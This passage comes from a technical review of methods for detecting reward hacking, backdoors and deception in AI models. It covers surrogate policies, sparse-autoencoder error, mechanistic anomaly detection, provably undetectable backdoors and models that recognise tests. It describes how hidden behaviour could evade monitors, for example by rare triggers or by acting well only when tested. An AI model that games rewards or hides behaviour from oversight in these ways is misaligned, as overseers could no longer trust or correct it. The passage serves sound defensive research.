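To test a detector, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer. Collisions are easy to label because a simulator records every crash. Nobody has a similar collection of naturally deceptive models with each output marked as honest or deceptive. *Four Bridges* could identify deception only because its researchers had built the game and knew which room was deadly. Most researchers therefore create the behaviour they want to detect. They train a model to misbehave when a trigger appears, or give it a faulty reward and let it exploit the fault, and then check whether the detector finds these cases.

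### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents with faulty rewards. In one simulation, an agent controls a car merging onto a highway. The designers want short commutes, but the reward measures average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp, which kept the highway traffic fast but left the car's passengers stuck. Exploiting a gap between a reward and its purpose is called reward hacking.

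The researchers trained policies of many sizes. One of them labelled each policy acceptable or problematic by its score on the true goal, and they left out ambiguous policies. For each task, they chose a trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network with acceptable but not outstanding results. A detector had to distinguish problematic policies from acceptable ones by comparing each with the trusted policy.

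The comparison runs the unknown policy and asks, at regular steps, what the trusted policy would have done in the same state. Both policies give a probability for each action, and one measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance:

$$H = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left(\sqrt{\pi(a|s)} - \sqrt{\pi_{\text{trusted}}(a|s)}\right)^2$$

The distance is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the policies have no action in common. If one policy tightens a restriction with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it alone, and the other reverses these probabilities, the distance is 0.4. A second measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares each policy's probabilities with the average of the two. The anomaly score for a whole policy is either the mean distance over the run or the range (the largest distance minus the smallest).

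Pan and colleagues measured success by AUROC. When each problematic policy is paired with each acceptable one, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the problematic policy scores higher.

| Task and fault in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, goals weighted wrongly | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the ramp | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
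| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, goals weighted wrongly | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID restrictions, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The samples are also tiny. The COVID task has only 6 × 7 = 42 pairs, so each pair changes the score by 2.4 points. The first detector ranked 19 pairs correctly and the last ranked 37.

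The researchers also report the F-1 score at the best-scoring threshold. This score combines precision with the share of problematic policies caught. On the first task, all three detectors scored 0.824. Flagging all ten policies would give the same score, since seven were problematic.

In the COVID task, the larger network tightened restrictions much earlier in an outbreak. The range may have worked best there because such a policy could match the trusted one on most days and differ sharply on a few, which would raise the range more than the mean. But the range performed close to chance on the second merging task, and an engineer without labelled policies would not know which score to use.

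Another difficulty is that the trusted policy performs only modestly. A better policy must also differ from it, so a large distance from the trusted policy can mean that a policy is better or worse.

Even so, comparing an agent with a trusted policy can reveal misaligned behaviour that comparing it with a distilled surrogate cannot. A tree distilled from the policy that stops the car would learn to stop it too, so the two would agree.

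### Why the reference has to come from outside

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a more general version of this argument for models trained on rewards from an automatic checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers. It compares two hypothetical worlds with the same checker and the same model. In one, every accepted answer is correct, while in the other, some accepted answers are hacks. The model produces the same answers and receives the same rewards in both, so the training records have the same distribution. No monitor that works only from those records can tell the two worlds apart.

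If a surrogate is distilled from the recorded answers, its disagreements with the agent would also be the same in both worlds. They might still point an engineer to answers worth checking, but the engineer would have to check those answers against information from outside the records, such as a correct answer or a verified policy.

Later work on language models often uses an earlier version of the same model as the reference. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compares a model's responses before and after reinforcement learning, using the internal representation of the reward model, the network that scores responses. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average, relative to how much the data normally vary in that direction. Reward-hacked responses consistently appeared as outliers. *IR³* (2026) instead infers a reward that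 would explain how training changed the model, then examines that reward for signs of hacking. It checks the inferred rewards by training models on five known reward functions.

The earlier version has the same drawback as Pan and colleagues' trusted policy, because training is supposed to change the model. The earlier version may also share any fault the model had from the start.

### Surrogates for a model's internal activity

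Researchers build surrogates for parts of a large language model's internal activity because nobody can distil its whole policy into a tree that people can read. The model processes text in pieces called tokens, and after each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites that list as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as a city or a rude tone.

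With x for the list of numbers, an SAE calculates

$$z = \text{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz$$

where z holds the strength of each feature, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and D turns the features back into a list like the original. Training makes x̂ close to x while penalising the use of many features. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used an SAE for the open model Llama 3.1 8B that describes lists of 4,096 numbers with a dictionary of 65,536 features, most of them inactive at any moment.

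An SAE's reconstruction error, x − x̂, is the part of the activity that the features do not reproduce. It plays the same role as the fidelity gap for a tree. A tree either matches the agent's action or does not, but an SAE almost always leaves some error, even on ordinary sentences, so an alarm has to distinguish unusual errors from the ones that are always present.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied that background error on about 247,000 tokens of ordinary text. A linear formula that predicts the error from the original activity x explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A similar formula for the size of the error explained 70% to 95%. Large SAEs also made large errors on mostly the same tokens as small ones. A simple threshold on the size of the error would therefore keep flagging the same kinds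 of ordinary text.

The researchers call the predictable part linear error and the remainder nonlinear error. As the dictionary grew, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size in the middle layers, so adding more features may never remove it. The researchers then trained a new SAE on each part. The one for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error. People would probably also find its features harder to interpret, because an automated test rated them about five percentage points lower. Both parts affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

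The split resembles one for trees, where some disagreements disappear with more depth and others come from the limits of the tree's form. Engels and colleagues suspect that the linear part contains features the SAE has not learned yet. The internal feature behind a rare backdoor could be one of them, so subtracting the linear part as routine and raising an alarm only on the rest might remove evidence of the backdoor.

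### Error nodes

*Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) extends the idea from single layers to chains of computation. It builds a "replacement model" by training readable features to imitate one type of component, the multi-layer perceptron, throughout an 18-layer language model. For a given prompt, it then draws an attribution graph, in which arrows show how the features influence one another and the model's next word.

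On its own, the replacement model is a rather unfaithful surrogate. The largest version agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the paper. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add the missing activity back so that the output matches the original exactly. The graph shows these additions as error nodes, which have arrows leading to later features but none leading in, because researchers can't use the method to determine what produced that activity.

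Adding the error back makes fidelity perfect but explains nothing more. If a backdoor worked through activity that the features miss, an engineer using the graph might trace a strange answer only as far as an error node. That would be a reason to investigate, but many ordinary prompts also rely on error nodes.

### Does the error rise on unusual inputs?

Suresh and colleagues tested this by training a small language model only on simple, typo-free children's stories, along with SAEs for its layers. Typos were therefore new to both. With a typo in every word, the number of active features rose by nearly 30%. The researchers combined this effect with the reconstruction error in a single "energy score":

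$$E = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

Here, s is the typical squared error in training, and pᵢ is the fraction of training examples in which feature i was active. A feature active in 1% of examples gets a weight of about 4.6, and one active in half gets a weight of zero, so rare features raise the score most.

The energy score separated clean text from text with typos at an AUROC of 0.815 when 20% of words had typos and 0.999 when 80% did. A Mahalanobis distance, which needs no SAE, scored 0.762 and 0.982 respectively. The energy score's results are for the combined score, so we can't tell from them how much the error contributes on its own.

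A high score also did not mean danger. Clean stories averaged 527.9, stories with typos in half their words 568.7, and passages of Shakespeare 600.4.

The researchers then ran a test closer to a safety problem. They gave 9,938 jailbreak prompts, written to get a model to answer requests it should refuse, to Llama 3.1 8B, and 4,571 worked. A detector that used only the number of active features correctly classified 67.8% of the prompts as successful or unsuccessful. Labelling every prompt "unsuccessful" would have been right 54% of the time. Since every prompt was an attempted jailbreak, the test did not measure how often the detector would flag ordinary requests.

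Other results are mixed. In *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026), an image inspection system's AUROC fell from 0.872 to 0.837 when it used only the part of its internal activity that an SAE could reproduce. The SAE's reconstruction error therefore carried some information about defects, but most of the useful signal was in the part it reproduced. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calculates its detection score from the SAE's features and does not use the error.

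Sometimes the error barely changes when the text does. The SAEs in *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) preserved the models' predictions well on Wikipedia articles, although the SAEs were trained on a different mix of data. The language models had probably been trained on the articles even though the SAEs had not, so this may have been an easy case. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) warns that flexible autoencoders can reproduce unfamiliar inputs accurately, a weakness they share with some student networks in factory inspection.

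Researchers have also used SAEs on backdoors directly. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) gives the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored copy, then looks for the features that changed most. This helps explain a known backdoor, but an engineer looking for an unknown one doesn't have the trigger and often doesn't have a clean copy of the model.

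### The diamond in the vault

An output can look normal even when its cause is abnormal. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Paul Christiano, 2022) gives the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. In the training data, no one tampers with the cameras, and they always show the diamond because it is there. Later, the AI steals the diamond and makes the cameras keep showing it. The pictures are the same as before, so comparing them with a prediction does not reveal the theft.

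Christiano proposes mechanistic anomaly detection, which means first finding the normal reason why the pictures show a diamond in the trusted data, then testing whether that reason still applies in each new case. This requires recognising when a different reason is at work, but nobody has to understand the reason itself.

Vaniver, a commenter on the post, objected that people often want an AI to do things for unusual reasons. Keeping a diamond in place means preserving the normal situation, but an AI looking for a new cancer treatment has to go beyond what it did in training. An alarm for unusual reasoning might therefore go off when the AI is doing something valuable. Novel but harmless states raise the same problem, except that here the novelty is in the model's internal reasoning.

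### Alice and Bob

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on models with two planted ways of answering. The model should answer correctly if the prompt mentions Alice and use a faulty rule if it mentions Bob. In one arithmetic version, the faulty rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36.

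In earlier data sets of this kind, every normal example contained the name Alice and every abnormal one the name Bob, so a detector could succeed by noticing the name. Johnston and colleagues replaced each name with a group of 16. They trained their detectors only on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with twelve other names from each group. Detection became harder or stayed the same in nearly every data set, and became much harder in many. Earlier detectors had therefore succeeded partly by noticing the name rather than recognising a different way of reasoning.

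The table gives the AUROC averaged over the detectors they tried.

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On arithmetic, the best detectors were perfect or nearly perfect. On the sentiment questions, the average detector did no better than guessing, although both models had learned to answer differently for the two groups. The population result for Llama is harder to interpret because, by accident, the correct answer was always "true" in the easy questions for Alice and never in the hard ones, so normal test questions also looked unusual.

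Detection performance depended more on the task than on the detector. The simplest detector measured the Mahalanobis distance between a new prompt's internal activity and that of the trusted examples. Another counted SAE features that had never been active in the trusted examples. Across data sets and layers, the two detectors' AUROC scores correlated at 0.99. The SAE made the activity easier to interpret, but it did not reveal anomalies that the detector using raw activity missed.

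Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, so Alice and Bob agree on some questions. With Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.83 on those questions and 0.79 on the ones where they disagreed. A surrogate that copied Alice's answers would match the model on every question where Alice and Bob agree, so it would never raise an alarm on those questions. Looking inside the model can therefore reveal differences that comparing answers cannot, at least in a test this simple.

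### Asking whether trusted examples explain an output

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests whether a model handles a new input in the same way as a small set of trusted inputs. The method changes the model's weights slightly and observes what else changes, without looking at internal activity.

If a network recognises aeroplanes partly by their wings, a small change to the weights that damages its wing detector should make it less confident about every photograph of an aeroplane. But if it labels another picture "aeroplane" because of a hidden checkerboard pattern, the same change may not affect its confidence in that label. The method makes hundreds or thousands of small random changes and records the loss after each one. The loss is a number that rises as the altered network becomes less confident in the original answer. The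 method then calculates the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted input.

An invented example with four changes shows the calculation:

| Photograph | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Correlation with the trusted photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted aeroplane | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| New aeroplane | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Picture with the trigger | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |

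The simplest score is the average correlation with all the trusted inputs, and a low average raises the alarm.

Keenan and colleagues first tested the method on image classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor, across four data sets. They measured success by the defence effectiveness rating:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{1 + (\text{fall in attack success}) - (\text{fall in normal accuracy})}{2}$$

This formula treats any rise in attack success or normal accuracy as no change. Their best version that judges each input as it arrives averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. With no loss of normal accuracy, 0.93 would mean that attacks succeed 86 percentage points less often, and 0.83 would mean 66 points.

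Those averages come from classifiers trained with the trigger in 5% of their images. When only 0.1% of the images had the trigger, the ratings fell to 0.63 and 0.59. For each detector that screens inputs, the researchers also picked the threshold that gave the highest rating. This is fair for comparing detectors, but someone who does not know the backdoor could not choose a threshold that way.

The researchers compared the method with four detectors that read language models' internal activity. In the simpler of two tests, a special tag in the prompt makes the model reply with a fixed hostile sentence. In the harder test, a short biography suggesting that the user is a software engineer triggers the same reply.

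| Model and trigger | Best of the four other detectors (AUROC) | Functional attribution (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, tag, early in backdoor training | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tag, later in training | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag, later in training | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The method also scored 1.000 on a model whose training had disguised the backdoor's internal traces.

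These figures are impressive, but the task is in one way easier than the diamond problem, because the hostile reply is always the same and plainly abnormal. A search for that sentence would also find every case. The image backdoors are a better test because "aeroplane" is a normal answer. A test with Alice and Bob is also better, because both answer "true" or "false". Keenan and colleagues tried an arithmetic version and separated the two perfectly. However, they used only the original two names, which Johnston and colleagues had found made detection easier, and their test questions were no harder than the training ones. They also examined all the test questions together, while a live monitor receives them one at a time.

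The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on Gemma, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the other detectors. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using this method only on the inputs that detector flags.

A low correlation does not show what caused it, because ordinary images from unfamiliar data sets and images altered to fool the classifier also scored as anomalous. When many inputs were available at once, the different kinds of input formed separate groups on a map of the correlations, which could help an engineer sort them.

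### A high AUROC and a rare trigger

AUROC does not depend on how rare anomalies are. The language-model tests used equal numbers of normal and triggered prompts, but in deployment a trigger might appear once in 10,000 prompts.

For a rare backdoor, the share of triggered prompts a detector catches at a very low false-alarm rate is more informative than its AUROC. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.98 because 2% of normal prompts score above every triggered prompt and the rest score below them all. To catch even one triggered prompt, it has to flag 2% of normal traffic, or about 200 false alarms for each real one. Another detector with the same AUROC might score half of the triggered prompts above all normal traffic, and it could catch those without any false alarms.

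### From planted backdoors to deception a model developed itself

Keenan and colleagues give a reason why success on backdoors might carry over to other hidden behaviour. Normal testing would reveal a hidden mechanism that disturbed the model's ordinary performance, so one that stays hidden should depend mostly on combinations of weights that can change without affecting ordinary answers. This is why losses on inputs that trigger the mechanism follow a different pattern from losses on trusted inputs. In principle, the argument applies to any behaviour that stays hidden in normal use, whether or not someone planted it.

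Researchers tested the idea in a network of about 12,500 weights that recognises handwritten digits. They ranked combinations of weights by how strongly changing each one affects ordinary answers. The first 208 combinations accounted for 90% of the network's sensitivity on normal images, but reaching 90% on images with the trigger took 1,605. The quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to work was 1.15, a fairly small margin. Nobody has confirmed the pattern in large models.

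The backdoor in that network was added in a second round of training, after the network had learned its task, which may have helped keep the backdoor separate from the skills used for the task. Deception that a model developed during its main training could be far more entangled with its ordinary skills. To mislead a user, a model has to understand the question, predict what the user will believe and write a plausible reply, and it does all of this when it is honest too. Changing the weights behind those skills would affect both honest and deceptive answers.

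Another problem is that some of a model's deceptive answers may end up in the trusted set if nobody recognises them. With a planted backdoor, researchers know which examples are clean. When Keenan and colleagues put triggered images into 5% of the trusted set, the AUROC of one version fell from 0.997 to 0.878, while images with a different trigger made almost no difference. In an extreme case such as *Four Bridges*, deception is the normal behaviour, so an honest answer would be the anomaly.

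Detectors do not always transfer, even from one planted behaviour to another. Johnston and colleagues adapted a method that had worked well on "sleeper agents", language models with a planted trigger for harmful behaviour. The method compares a model's internal activity on true and false statements. It averaged an AUROC of only 0.64 on their Mistral models, although changing the statements to suit the new task may have weakened it.

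A failure on planted behaviour is therefore easier to interpret than a success. If a detector misses a crude trigger in a small model, there is little reason to rely on it for something subtler. But a detector might succeed for reasons specific to that trigger, as the detectors that learned Alice's name did.

Researchers can get closer to natural misbehaviour by giving a model opportunities to cheat instead of training it to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) adds loopholes to text-based games so that software can verify whenever a model exploits one, which gives every run a reliable label. Researchers could run disagreement alarms and mechanistic detectors on the same games and compare honest wins with hacked ones. Exploiting a loophole is not the same as deceiving someone about it, but such a test would at least show whether a detector trained on honest play flags a model that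 has found its own way to cheat.

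## Whether a policy could hide where the surrogate is wrong

Researchers who plant a backdoor know where to look for it. Harmful behaviour would be harder to catch if it occurred only in very rare states, or in states where the surrogate already makes mistakes. How much harder depends on whether engineers rely on a fidelity score or on an alarm.

### Rare behaviour, scores and alarms

Suppose a hidden behaviour changes one of the drone team's choices in every 100 missions. A full-length mission has 1,000 choices, so the behaviour affects one choice in 100,000 and can lower fidelity by at most 0.001 percentage points. A test set of 20,000 pairs, the size Farooq and Iqbal used, would contain no example of it about 82% of the time. A single example would lower measured fidelity by 0.005 points, but chance typically moves the score by about 0.1 points.

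An alarm compares the agent with the tree in one state at a time, so averaging does not hide the behaviour. However, the alarm does not go off if the tree has learned the behaviour too. The table is based on the assumption that engineers distil the tree from every choice the agent makes in 1,000 missions.

| Hidden behaviour occurs once in | Largest effect on fidelity (points) | Expected examples in the distillation data | Chance of no examples |
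|---|---|---|---|
| 100 missions | 0.001 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 1,000 missions | 0.0001 | 1 | 37% |
| 10,000 missions | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100,000 missions | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 99% |

As the behaviour becomes rarer, the score becomes less useful, but the alarm becomes more likely to sound when the behaviour finally occurs.

Someone still has to take the alarm seriously. Suppose the tree and the network disagree in 0.1% of calm states and 20% of crowded ones, and the hidden behaviour occurs in one state in 100,000 of either kind. It would cause about one disagreement in 100 in calm states but only one in 20,000 in crowded states, where so many alarms would probably have led an operator to stop paying attention. The tree's mistakes can also prevent an alarm. If the tree wrongly predicts "up" where the network normally chooses "right", a hidden rule that makes the network choose "up" will make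 the two agree.

### Backdoors that no search can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on its own records, but spot checks miss odd behaviour on rare inputs. A dishonest company could keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly.

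The researchers proved that any classifier can contain such a backdoor without queries revealing it. Without the key, nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof assumes that digital signatures, which authenticate messages and software, are secure. For two simple training methods, the researchers also proved, under other cryptographic assumptions, that even someone with the model's full weights and training data cannot tell whether it has a backdoor.

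Distilling a tree and searching for states where it disagrees with the model is one way of querying the model. If the search gave noticeably different results for the backdoored model and the original, it would be a test for the backdoor, and the proof rules out such a test. The fidelity score and the list of disagreements would therefore look the same for both models.

The defender has an advantage once the model is in use, because the attacker has to submit an altered application. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* distinguishes static detection, which examines a model without any particular input, from dynamic detection, which checks whether the current input is a trigger. A tree distilled from ordinary applications would probably treat the altered application like the original, so the tree and the model would disagree when the model approved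 it.

### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied dynamic detection as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f from some class, such as decision trees up to a certain size.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
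3. The attacker picks a second function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which. The defender can examine the function in full.

The share ε limits the fidelity gap between the clean function and the backdoored one. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could take any two functions that differ on one input and call either of them the original, and the defender could only guess which one was backdoored.

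If computing time is unlimited, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The number d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Defence works when ε is far smaller than 1/d.

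### Why learning gives a defence

The defender's winning strategy is to check for disagreement. The defender trains many models, each on an independent sample of the suspicious function's answers, and takes a majority vote of their predictions for the current input. If the vote differs from the function's answer, the defender flags the input.

Each sample has to be large enough for a model to learn the ordinary behaviour from it, but small enough that it probably misses the hidden behaviour. Christiano and colleagues use about m = 1/(5ε) examples, so a sample has at most about a one in five chance of including any input on which f and f* differ. A good learner then errs on at most d/m of inputs. With d = 20 and ε = 1/100,000, each new model trains on about 20,000 answers and errs at most 0.1% of the time. With a few thousand votes, the defender wins the game at least about 99.7% of the time.

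In the game, half of the inputs are triggers. The proof allows false alarms on up to 0.2% of ordinary inputs, so if only one input in 100,000 is a trigger, there could be 200 false alarms for each trigger.

The best learner in this proof can take impractically long to run, but the argument works with any fast learner. Christiano and colleagues therefore proved that every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. A class is efficiently learnable if an algorithm can use random examples to find a rule that is very probably almost right in a reasonable time.

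The proof also requires a learner that can reproduce the ordinary function almost perfectly. A drone tree without access to messages cannot do that, however many samples engineers draw. All such trees would make the same mistakes, so a vote among them would not correct those mistakes.

ARC doubts that this strategy would work against a model that learned to deceive during ordinary training. Such a model would misbehave when its reasoning suggested that it was no longer in training, rather than on a randomly chosen input. Training a fresh model could also produce the same deception. A small decision tree is unlikely to develop such reasoning, but it is also unlikely to predict the behavior of a model capable of it.

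### Why trees are easier to defend than to learn

If the function is a decision tree, the defender may not need to learn anything. Suppose inputs consist of yes-or-no features and every combination is equally likely. A leaf k questions deep then receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs.

Let the trigger reach a leaf at depth k₁ in the original tree and at depth k₂ in the backdoored one. The trees give conflicting answers on every input that reaches both of these leaves, and such inputs make up at least 2^−(k₁+k₂) of the total. Since the trees may differ on at most a share ε,

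$$k_1 + k_2 \ge \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$$

If ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, the two depths add up to at least 40, so one of them is at least 20. In an original tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a depth of 20 or more with probability at most 1,000 × 2⁻²⁰, about 0.1%. The deep leaf is therefore almost certainly in the backdoored tree, and the defender can flag any input that reaches that depth.

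This check takes no longer than running the tree once and needs no examples. Christiano and colleagues did not know of an efficient way to learn such trees from random examples alone, even when the inputs are evenly distributed.

The check works only if the trigger is extremely rare. With ε at one in 100,000, the depths add up to only 17. This total is uninformative for a tree with 1,000 leaves, because ordinary leaves in such a tree are about ten questions deep. Drone states are also far from evenly distributed. The check would protect a tree that controls the drones, but it does not reveal a backdoor in a network that the tree imitates.

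### Why general circuits are not efficiently defendable

A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates, and circuits are roughly as expressive as neural networks. Christiano and colleagues proved that no fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing against circuits in general, even when given the whole circuit and the trigger.

The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that software can scramble programs so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. Learning does not help because some circuits give answers that no efficient learner can predict. A surrogate for such a circuit would disagree with it about half the time, with or without a trigger.

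The drone policy is not like that, since a tree predicts 97.9% of its choices. But this shows only that most of the policy is learnable. It doesn't limit what the network does in the other 2.1% of states, so the worst-case bound had to count every disagreement as a possible accident.

Christiano and colleagues consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce the circuits in their proof, though trained networks are often hard to read in a looser sense. Developers can also observe the whole training process, which the defender in the game cannot do. In the game, a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily recognise the trigger.

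Methods that look at how a model computes its answer, as the depth check does, might work better against deception than methods based on learning, but they are not simple to design. Christiano and colleagues describe a backdoored formula in which every gate regularly receives every possible pattern of inputs, so checking each gate for unusual inputs would find nothing.

### Backdoors that enter through training data

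*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only add examples to the training data is in a weaker position. To install the backdoor, the training run has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the run and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot install a backdoor whose rule is too hard for that defender to learn.

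Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. Accuracy in the table gives equal weight to triggers and other inputs, so guessing scores 50%. The first three rows show the range across the models, and the last row shows the range of averages for three attacks from earlier research.

| Trigger rule | Trigger examples | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
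| Learnable | 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% |
| Learnable | 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard to learn | 10,000 | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Three earlier attacks | 10,000 | 79–90% | 80–88% |

The defender kept pace with the attacker in every case, but only because Kaneko supplied the labelled examples. In practice, getting them is the hard part. If a backdoor appears once in 100 drone missions, collecting 1,000 examples takes about 100,000 missions. A disagreement alarm could help by saving candidate states for engineers to check. Kaneko also tried an existing method that searches a model for likely triggers. Its examples were good enough for simple rules, but with the most complex rule, the defender did not reach 95% accuracy in most runs, even with 10,000 examples.

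The result covers only backdoors that enter through the labels of training examples. It therefore does not contradict the impossibility proofs, which concern attackers who control the weights, the randomness used in training or the function itself.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands without first checking for germs. These methods aim to avoid relying on the model's answer to the one input that an attacker may have prepared.

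Their introductory example is an addition program that gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Suppose the numbers wrap around at 100, like a two-digit counter. To add 7 and 5, the user picks a random number, say 40, and uses the program to compute 7 + 40 and 5 − 40. The correct answers are 47 and 65, which the program then adds to get 12. All three calls are correct more than half the time, so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

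The researchers extended this approach to tasks whose correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula. The user queries the model on random inputs that each look ordinary on their own, then combines its answers. The researchers also showed how to build an entire clean model by querying the suspicious one, for another group of tasks that includes those where a shallow decision tree gives nearly all the correct answers. In each case, the result is essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor.

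The user can check everything these guarantees assume about the suspicious model, but the guarantees also assume a lot about the task. The best action for a drone can change abruptly when a neighbour moves one cell, so a linear formula would describe it poorly. If a shallow tree described the best actions well, engineers could build a clean tree and let it fly the drones, much as they might put a surrogate in control. The clean model would also be accurate only on average, which would not be enough if its errors occurred close to other drones.

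Simpler remedies are less dependable. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) considered adding random noise to each input, which works only if the user knows roughly how large the attacker's changes can be. They also showed that a backdoor can survive further training. A provider could instead prove that it ran a standard training procedure correctly, including the random choices, but this takes much more computation. It also does not suit a customer who is paying for the provider's expertise and so has no standard procedure to specify.

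### Surrogates chosen to flatter a model

The surrogate can be misleading if the company that built the model also supplies the explanation. Fairwashing means explaining an unfair model with a surrogate that looks fairer than the model is. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) measured how much fidelity a surrogate loses when it is made to look fairer. They used models that predict income, responses to bank marketing, reoffending and credit default, and looked for surrogates at most half as unfair as the model.

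| Prediction task | Fidelity of surrogates at most half as unfair |
|---|---|
| Income | above 92% |
| Response to bank marketing | above 96% |
| Reoffending | above 81% |
| Credit default | above 90% |

A small fidelity gap can hide a large difference between groups. If fidelity is 95% and all the disagreements fall in a group that makes up 20% of the population, the surrogate's approval rate for that group can differ from the model's by up to 25 percentage points.

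Such a surrogate had similar fidelity on new people, so an auditor might not expose it by testing it on them. Its fidelity also stayed high when it was compared with models it wasn't built to explain. One surrogate matched the neural network it was built to explain in 95% of cases and matched three other models in 93% to 95%.

Aïvodji and colleagues propose measuring the risk of fairwashing by the range of unfairness among all surrogates that reach a given fidelity. If some of these surrogates look much fairer than the model, a company could choose one of them to make the model seem fair. The range was wider for predicting income than for predicting reoffending, and fairwashing was also easier for income in the experiments.

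Engineers could apply the same measure to safety by finding the lowest and highest collision probabilities among all drone trees with at least 97.9% fidelity, rather than calculating the probability for just one tree. A wide range would mean that a low collision probability from one tree depends heavily on who picked the tree.

### Policies that are hard to predict or recognise tests

Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026) found in *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)* that agents can become harder to predict with shallow trees while still doing their task, though deeper or adaptive surrogates might give a different result. A falling fidelity score during training is therefore worth investigating even when the agent performs well.

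Some models also recognise tests. Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of behavioural-test transcripts without writing this down, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. However, no model tested in Souly (2026), *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, could reliably distinguish the UK AI Security Institute's scenarios from real use.

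If a policy behaves well only in tests, a surrogate distilled from those tests will copy the good behaviour and score well on fidelity. The disagreement rate should then be higher in deployment than in tests. Engineers can watch for this by comparing the two rates, though an ordinary change in conditions can also raise the rate in deployment.

### Choosing the surrogate and the test states independently

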